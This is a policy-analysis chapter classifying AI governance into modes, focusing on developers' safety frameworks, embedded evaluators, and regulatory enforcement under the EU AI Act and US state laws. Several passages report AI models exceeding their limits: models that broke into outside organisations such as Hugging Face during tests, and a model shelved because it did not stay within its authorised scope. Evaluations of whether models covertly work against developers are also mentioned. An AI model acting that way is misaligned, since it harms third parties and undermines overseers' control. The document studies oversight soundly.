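A strict typology puts each case in exactly one category, and the four modes seem to fail that standard on the evidence of the people who developed them. Kern and Alber concede that the modes may overlap and that individual measures often combine several of them. Bulkeley and Kern's table lists green travel plans under both the consumer role and the enabling role. The objection is that if a measure fits two categories, its classification depends on who classifies it.

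Many "measures" are bundles whose components a researcher can classify separately. For example, Bulkeley and Kern discuss Munich's Extended Climate Protection Programme under enabling, but it paid subsidies and offered roof space for solar panels, both of which are resources. It also included working groups that brought potential investors together with companies that had the right expertise. Under the distinction drawn above, the subsidies and roof space are provision and the working groups are enabling, so each of these components belongs to one mode even though the programme as a whole belongs to two.

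An invented AI programme shows how a full set of measures can be divided among the modes. Suppose a government worries that new models could help criminals break into computer networks. Parliament requires developers to notify an agency 30 days before they release a frontier model. A public institute offers to test the model, and the developer may decline. The government gives universities free computing time to design better tests, and the agency invites developers to a meeting every three months to compare methods. Ministries may use only models that the institute has tested. In the programme's first year, one developer gets a bad test result and decides not to release its model.

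| Component | Governor | Governed | If the governed refuses | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify the agency | Parliament, through the agency | Developers | The agency can fine the company | Regulatory |
| Test by consent | Public institute | Developer | No test takes place | Provision |
| Free computing time | Government | Universities | The university goes without | Provision |
| Meetings on test methods | Agency | Developers | The company misses the meeting | Enabling |
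| Ministries may use only tested models | Government | Government | Not needed, since both are the same | Internal |
| Purchase contracts for tested models | Government | Developers | The company loses the sale | Provision |
| Decision to hold back the model | Developer | Developer | Not needed, since both are the same | Internal |

The rule for ministries has two rows because it affects both government officials and the companies that want to sell to them. The developer's decision to withhold its model has a row, even though no official made it, because the classification would otherwise omit the act that kept the model off the market.

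The split also makes a change in the law easier to follow. If parliament made the institute's test compulsory and backed it with a fine, the test would move from provision to regulatory and the other rows would not change. The decision to hold back a model would remain internal unless the agency also gained the power to forbid a release.

Splitting a measure into components answers the objection only when the overlap arises because the measure combines several of them. A grant is a single component that fit the definitions of both enabling and provision, so settling its mode required a rule about resources and recognition. The critics are partly right, because the original definitions do overlap for grants.

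Vague wording can also make a measure hard to classify. Southampton's draft local plan said that anyone applying to build would need to show that they had used passive solar design "where possible". The clause was regulatory if planners could reject an application on that ground, and enabling if they could only encourage builders to think about sunlight. The wording doesn't settle this, so a researcher has to find out what happened to applicants who ignored the clause. Researchers will need to do the same for AI laws that require "appropriate" tests.

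A table of components can also hide how they work together. In the invented programme, a developer might accept the voluntary test mainly to stay on good terms with the agency that can fine it for late notice. The test is still provision, since the developer could lawfully refuse it, but far fewer developers might accept it if there were no duty to notify. Where there is evidence of such a link, the researcher should record it beside the two components.

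## The internal mode: how developers and public bodies govern their own conduct

The main example of the internal mode in AI is a developer's safety framework. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first one in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar documents. Some laws now require developers to publish a framework, but developers still choose most of what goes into it.

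### From a threshold to a decision

A developer that governs itself starts by deciding which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets several of these capability thresholds. A model reaches one of them if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

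Other thresholds are harder to define, such as Anthropic's threshold for when AI has automated AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and at double the rate it grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, the threshold isn't met, even if progress would be much slower without them.

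The developer then tests the model against each threshold. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure that results reveal much beyond the settings of the test. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and the assessment was more subjective than the company would like.

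If a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to choose safeguards. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic uses programs that screen requests to the model and its answers, controls on which users are exempt from that screening, and security against theft of the model's weights. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards during development. The earlier requirement makes sense because a capable model can do damage before it is released. In July 2026, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

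Someone must then have the authority to stop a release. At Anthropic, experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

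Finally, somebody should check whether the company followed its own procedure. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after a year under its first policy and published the results. It had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. It then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be true, and few companies publish such a list, but a developer that sets its own deadlines can also extend them after missing one.

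### Three lines of defence

Large companies, especially banks, often divide risk management among three lines of defence. Operating teams manage the risks their own work creates. A risk function sets limits, gives advice and challenges the operating teams. Internal audit checks whether the other two are doing their jobs, and reports to the board so that the managers it examines can't suppress its findings. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) applies the model to AI companies and argues that it could help them find risks that nobody is covering.

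In a developer, the operating teams are the researchers who train a model and the engineers who turn it into a product. The risk function is the Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI and the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic. The officer not only challenges other people's decisions but also approves models, interprets the policy and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken it. To limit the danger of combining these roles, Anthropic lets staff report instead to an executive who doesn't work under the officer. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

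Internal audit is harder to find. Anthropic promises a regular internal review of how it carries out the policy, but does not specify who conducts the review or whom they report to. About once a year it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, which could include checking that the right people signed a Risk Report. The outside review does not assess whether the company's decisions, such as signing the report, were right.

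At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions. The foundation is the nonprofit that heads the group. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that when OpenAI restructured, the nonprofit kept total control only over the narrow domain of safety and security decisions, and that state attorneys general secured commitments about those decisions. If a state can enforce those commitments, this part of OpenAI's self-governance has a regulatory element.

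### Two frameworks in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This promise did not mention competitors. It stayed in the policy until February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, dropped it. Later versions have not restored it.

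Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research on the best models. The company now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't.

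Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, and it must delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. In other cases, Anthropic may still pause and says it would strongly consider doing so.

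GovAI thinks it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. This is a reasonable defence, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic has broken its promise. They could have caught a breach of the old promise if Anthropic had released a model without adequate safeguards, but they would have to know what Anthropic believes about its competitors to catch a breach of the new one. The company also now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so outsiders can see more of its reasoning even though they have less to hold it to.

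OpenAI's framework still requires safeguards at both levels, although the company has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. After further tests, it designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

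OpenAI planned to offer the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first, then extend access for defensive work. It took a similar approach in November with GPT-6 Cyber, another model with a Critical rating, which it released to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used that model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Who gets access matters a great deal because attackers could exploit such flaws if they found them before Mozilla, which makes Firefox, repaired them.

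A Critical rating therefore leads to restrictions, but OpenAI's leaders decide how strong they need to be. The rules may also change soon, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

### A release that did not happen

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a developer's own safety review can stop a release. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October 2026 but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also describes OpenAI's release process, in which a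 model needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before it moves to public use.

This refusal was costly because a planned release is worth a lot of money. The reported problem was the model's behaviour, which a capability threshold alone would not have caught, since a model can be no more capable than its predecessor and still be worse at following its instructions.

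But this is one refusal, and it came when OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful. Its models had broken into another company two months earlier, and it had already paused some of its training. We don't know whether the same gate would have stopped a release in a quieter year, with a competitor about to release a similar model. Outsiders also have little information beyond the company's brief explanation and press reports, so they can't check how bad the test results were or who made the decision.

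### Letting evaluators in

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to staff and records as well as the finished model.

The negotiations that followed were difficult. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, because they feared trade secrets would leak. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

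Ten days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. OpenAI followed in November with four pilot projects, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the arrangements.

| Developer | Evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main terms |
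|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Six staff with employee-like access; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model tests, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour | Anthropic pays for the work |
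| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| OpenAI | METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run; the scope of a second project is not yet settled |
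| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |

Anthropic has largely kept its pledge in METR's case. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. The other two arrangements are at an early stage and much weaker.

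OpenAI has not yet kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees at all. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

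The pilots still have value. Apollo Research can publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes, and its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that it has the right to explain publicly what it could not examine. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a gap that matters more than the missing messages. An internal audit would check this, and METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to one because it covers Anthropic's practices.

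Access also depends on whether employees dare to talk. In the autumn OpenAI fired three staff members, two of whom said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, their former colleagues may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

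### Governments as users of AI

Governments also govern themselves when they write rules for their own use of AI. In April 2025 the United States Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies on the president's behalf, issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires each agency to have a chief AI officer. If an agency uses AI as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, it must test the system in advance, assess its likely impact, monitor it, and give the people affected a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system.

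The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but must give written reasons and report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget. The agency must also publish a summary of its waivers. Neither developer has an equivalent summary, though the practice would be easy to copy.

Unlike a developer, an agency usually buys a model that somebody else has trained, so it can refuse to use the model but can't repair it. It has no product to sell, though it may still want to keep a faulty system that saves staff time. The memorandum governs only federal agencies, and it exempts national security systems, where some of the most dangerous uses are likely to be.

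### How to judge self-governance

Four things help an outsider judge whether an organisation really governs itself. It should publish its criteria before it tests, because otherwise it can set them to fit the results. A named person should be able to refuse approval, so that everyone knows who is responsible if nobody refuses. The organisation should keep a record of refusals, since a review that has never blocked anything may be unnecessary or may approve everything. Someone outside the organisation should be able to check all of this.

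| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Capability thresholds, some of which need much judgement | High and Critical levels | Minimum practices for high-impact uses |
| Who can refuse | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Chief AI officer, who can also grant waivers |
| Record of refusals | No list required; Risk Reports explain decisions to go ahead | Individual announcements, such as GPT-6.1 Astra | Waivers recorded and summarised in public |
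| Outside checking | METR, and a yearly review of procedure | Four pilots with narrow scope | The Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the same government |

The record of refusals is the weakest of the four at both developers. Without it, we can count the releases but not the models that a review stopped or delayed.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks in more detail, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already in use among the 12 would have scored 52%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new ideas. Almost none of the companies stated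 in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or named the capabilities at which they would pause development.

These scores predate Anthropic's rewrite, and they measure what companies have written down. A developer could score well and then ignore its framework, or score badly and still hold back a dangerous model. Transparency scores have a similar limit. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* awards a point because OpenAI disclosed the name of its web crawler and explained how websites can block it. Such disclosure is necessary for outside checking, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would stop a release.

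### Knowledge, money and reach

The strongest argument for self-governance is that developers know their models best. They can test a model months before anyone else sees it, and they know how they trained it. Anthropic says the purpose of embedded evaluation is to close this gap between what developers and outsiders know.

Developers can also act faster than legislatures. OpenAI concluded one evening that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and told the public the next day. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after the February rewrite. But that rewrite shows that a company can weaken a rule as easily as strengthen it.

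The main argument against self-governance is that executives have a conflict of interest, because they decide whether a model is safe enough and also answer for the company's income. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court has not yet ruled on the allegation, but the conflict of interest exists whether or not it is true.

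Outside evaluators only partly reduce the conflict, because the developer chooses them and may pay them. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly and already runs a joint business group with it (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

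The conflict probably does the most damage when the evidence is unclear. A model that plainly fails a test is hard to defend to colleagues, and GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a company can refuse to go ahead in such a case. But whether AI has doubled the speed of research is a matter of judgement, and an executive who wants to go ahead can usually find a respectable reading of the data that allows it. The most important thresholds depend on this kind of judgement, which is a good reason to have someone without a stake in the answer decide whether they have been met.

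Self-governance also binds only the developer that adopts it. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, no other company had to hold back a similar model. This limit weakens even a developer's own rules, since Anthropic gave up its earlier promise because it could not bind its competitors. Anthropic concludes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

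## The regulatory mode: licences, compliance duties and outside verification

Only a public authority can bind developers that have made no promises of their own. It must decide how much to demand before anyone may use a model. It might only require the developer to publish a document, without needing approval, or it might make the developer wait for official permission. Each additional demand gives the regulator more power over a release but requires it to know more to use that power well.

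| Option | What the developer must do | What the regulator must know | What the regulator can stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish facts about the model, such as test results | Whether the facts are complete and true | False or missing statements | Staff time; competitors may learn secrets |
| Registration | Give an authority its name and contact details | Which companies fall under the law | Work by unregistered companies | A form and perhaps a fee |
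| Required safety framework | Write, publish and follow a framework | Whether the company's conduct matches its document | Departures from the document | A safety team and good records |
| Required audit | Let an outsider check its conduct | Whether the auditor is competent and independent | Operating without an audit | Fees, and access to confidential material |
| Prior licence | Wait for approval | Whether this particular model is safe enough | Any release | Delay, expert staff, and useful models wrongly refused |

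Disclosure and registration rules leave the release decision with the developer, as does a required framework if the developer sets its own danger levels. An audit can embarrass a developer into changing its decision, but only a licensing requirement lets the government make that decision. A government can combine these options, and often should, because an agency can't audit companies it doesn't know about.

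Before any of this, the regulator has to decide which companies to concentrate on. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* lists five tasks for a regulator, taken from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin: identifying who is at risk, setting a tolerable level of risk, assessing the risk, sorting cases into categories, and allocating staff and money by category. It also objects that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty, where nobody can calculate how likely a bad outcome is. This matters little for a registration rule but is a serious problem for a licensing agency, which has to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable without being able to measure it.

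### Permission first or penalty afterwards

Under a licence, nobody may release a model until the regulator approves it. Under a compliance duty, a developer may release the model without waiting for approval, and the regulator steps in only if the developer breaks a rule. The safety standard can be the same in both cases, but the burden of proof differs. A licence applicant must show that its model is safe enough, while an agency enforcing a duty must show that the developer broke a rule.

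When a licensing office has too few engineers, applications pile up and models stay off the market, whereas when an agency enforcing a duty is understaffed, models go out and nobody checks them. A legislature that expects to underfund its regulator should consider which outcome it would prefer.

A penalty after the event is a poor remedy for irreversible harm. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own machines, but not one whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

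Some compliance duties resemble licences because they must be met before a product is sold. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring or border control, to pass a conformity assessment, register the system in an EU database and sign a declaration before selling it. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial change. But for most high-risk uses the Act lets the provider carry out the assessment itself, so no official has to approve the system. Amendments to the Act postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

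A ban is stricter than a licence because nobody can grant permission. The Act's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the rate for developers of general-purpose models who neglect their duties.

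### The enforcement pyramid

When a company breaks a compliance duty, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommend in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that the regulator start with persuasion and escalate only if the company resists. They draw the options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. Above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the top, licence revocation. The regulator moves back down when the company starts to co-operate.

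The argument is that punishing every first offence is expensive, because it takes up inspectors' and lawyers' time, and that it teaches companies that would have co-operated to hide their mistakes. Relying only on persuasion, however, rewards companies that were never going to comply. Persuasion works better when companies know that the regulator can escalate if they don't comply.

The pyramid depends on conditions that AI doesn't always meet. The regulator has to see how the company responds, which is hard when the relevant conduct happens inside a training run. It also has to deal with the same company several times. Five or ten frontier developers releasing models every few months would give it plenty of opportunities, but the first release could already do catastrophic damage. For dangers of that kind, a regulator needs the power to start near the top of the pyramid, at least for long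 enough to stop the release. A licensing system includes that power, whereas a system of duties needs a separate power to order a model off the market.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including by deliberately attacking them), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that the Commission expects these providers to address, including chemical and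 nuclear incidents and loss of control.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, but does not need its approval. Releasing the weights openly does not exempt such a model.

A provider can show that it complies with the Act by signing a code of practice that independent experts drew up in 2025. Signing is optional, but the Act's duties apply either way. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described the use of external experts as an obligation of the Act, but Article 55 requires evaluation without saying that an outsider must do it. The detailed commitment on external evaluators is in the code, so a provider that never signed would have more room to argue that its own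 tests are enough.

The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, so two models from the same company can face different rules.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, closely resembles the hypothetical law on safety frameworks described earlier. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they set its danger levels themselves. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. All covered developers must publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They must also report critical safety incidents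 to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but has shorter deadlines and a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers have had to register since November 2026, and the main duties begin on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

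| Law | Highest level in the first table | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Disclosure and required risk management, with outside testing through the code | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Required framework | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
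| New York RAISE Act | Registration and required framework | State attorney general, with the new office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of these laws makes a developer wait for approval, but their maximum penalties differ greatly. A developer with a worldwide turnover of 20 billion euros that negligently breaks its duties under the AI Act could be fined up to 600 million euros, or about 11 days of sales. The maximum is 3% of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. By comparison, a company with $20 billion in revenue earns SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation in less than half an hour.

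Even the maximum fine of 600 million euros may not deter a company if the chance of paying it is small. A company that put that chance at one in ten would count the fine as a cost of 60 million, and might still go ahead with a release worth 200 million. An order to withdraw the model, unlike a fine, removes the income that made the breach worthwhile. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber big fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a one-off penalty.

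### Europe's first four months of enforcement

Before August 2026, the Commission had a law but depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, another model with strong hacking abilities, but did not get access, although Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it.

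The Commission's powers now resemble the enforcement pyramid. It can talk to a provider informally. Article 91 lets it send a formal request for information, which must state its legal basis, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. Article 93 lets it ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses access for an evaluation can face a fine under Article 101. Developers could previously decline to give the Commission access to their models, but that access now belongs to the regulatory mode under the test used earlier to assign modes.

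The Commission used Article 91 within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One, sent to leading developers, covered security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring of models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead describes the 30 companies' replies as concerning safety and security. It adds that a request does not in itself establish a breach.

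In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was also building secure test environments to examine models without relying on what the companies told it.

In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their models broke into outside organisations during tests over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

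On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more specific questions, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had since changed. Four weeks later, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as December (Newpost, *Bloomberg*, 2026).

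Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the company places it on the market. A developer could argue that this exemption covers a model that escaped during a pre-release test. However, the same article excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, and a break-in at another company happens in real-world conditions. The developer would answer that it never meant to test there.

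Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. *Beyond Training* cites legal research that partly supports her, finding that the Act covers AI systems a company uses internally, with only narrow exceptions. The companies' argument is weakest where the model was already on sale. It has some force for unreleased models, and a court may have to settle that question. If the companies won, the Act would have a large gap, because an unreleased model can cause harm before any of the duties begin.

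### Who does the checking

The Commission's questions show how much a regulator depends on the company it regulates for facts. One solution is to put a third party between them. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship among a regulator that sets the rules, a target that the rules apply to, and an intermediary that helps the regulator reach the target. A familiar example of an intermediary is an accountant who audits a listed company for the benefit of a stock market regulator.

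Intermediaries can bring expertise and staff that the regulator lacks. They can also distort the rules, because they have their own interests and often decide in practice what a vague standard means. In most AI proposals, the intermediary is a third-party verifier, a body independent of both developer and regulator that checks the developer's safety claims. *Beyond Training* discusses another candidate, the cloud companies that rent out computing power. They could identify their customers, keep records and cut off access, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules.

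Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. The state is the regulator, the auditor is the intermediary and the developer is the target. This goes further than SB 53 because an outsider has to check whether the company kept its commitments. It differs from the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI because a law requires the audit, so a developer can't end it by ending a contract. But a yearly audit reviews past conduct, and a developer that released a dangerous model just after one audit could go almost a year before the next. A frontier model may have several successors by then.

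There is not yet agreement on who is qualified to audit a frontier model. AB 1405, as introduced in California in 2025, would address this by requiring auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. This would make the auditor a target of regulation as well as an intermediary, in Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal's terms. Enrolment helps to find and remove bad auditors, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining ones are competent.

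SB 813, introduced in the same year, proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain a defence in certain lawsuits over injuries that its model had caused.

| Scheme | Regulator | Intermediary | Target | If the target declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | State of Illinois | Independent auditor | Developer | It breaks the law |
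| California AB 1405, as introduced | State agency | None | Auditor | It may not carry out the audits the bill covers |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Attorney general | Private certifying organisation | Developer that opts in | It keeps its ordinary liability |

### Ball's case for private governance

Ball (2025) gives the fullest argument for such a bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers could opt in to oversight by a private body, which would verify that they meet a heightened standard of care. In return, when customers misuse their models, the law would protect developers from tort liability, the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed. Government would authorise as many of these private bodies as it saw fit and oversee them.

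Ball doubts that a central regulator or the usual standard-setting process could adapt quickly enough to keep up with the technology, and he has political objections to concentrating the task in one agency. Several private bodies could instead try different technical standards and verification methods and compete on cost. He argues that it makes sense to run these experiments in parallel because nobody knows how best to govern frontier AI. These bodies could also pass safety findings between rival developers, who might breach competition law if they shared them directly.

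He would also have these bodies oversee companies rather than individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly, so it is hard to define where one model ends and the next begins. A rule for the company can also cover its security, its research practices and the models it uses only internally. This part of the argument is persuasive and doesn't depend on the rest, because a public regulator could supervise companies too.

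Ball calls his scheme a voluntary regulatory regime. Under the four-step procedure for assigning modes, it has two parts. The offer to developers is closer to provision, because those that opt in receive a legal benefit and those that stay out face no new sanction. The regulatory part applies to the private bodies, which need government authorisation before they can certify anyone, so the scheme in effect licenses verifiers instead of developers.

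The most obvious objection to letting developers choose their verifiers is that verifiers may compete to be lenient, since a developer has little reason to pick the strictest. There is good evidence of this in other fields. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For one group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants went on to cut their pollution.

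Ball anticipates a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it. The government's power to authorise verifiers should help, since a body that lost its approval would have nothing to sell. But officials can only punish leniency they can recognise, and recognising it takes much of the expertise that the private bodies were supposed to supply. Copying the Gujarat reforms would be a stronger protection, but developers could no longer choose their verifier, which would remove much of the competition that Ball values. I see no way to get the stronger protection and keep all of the competition.

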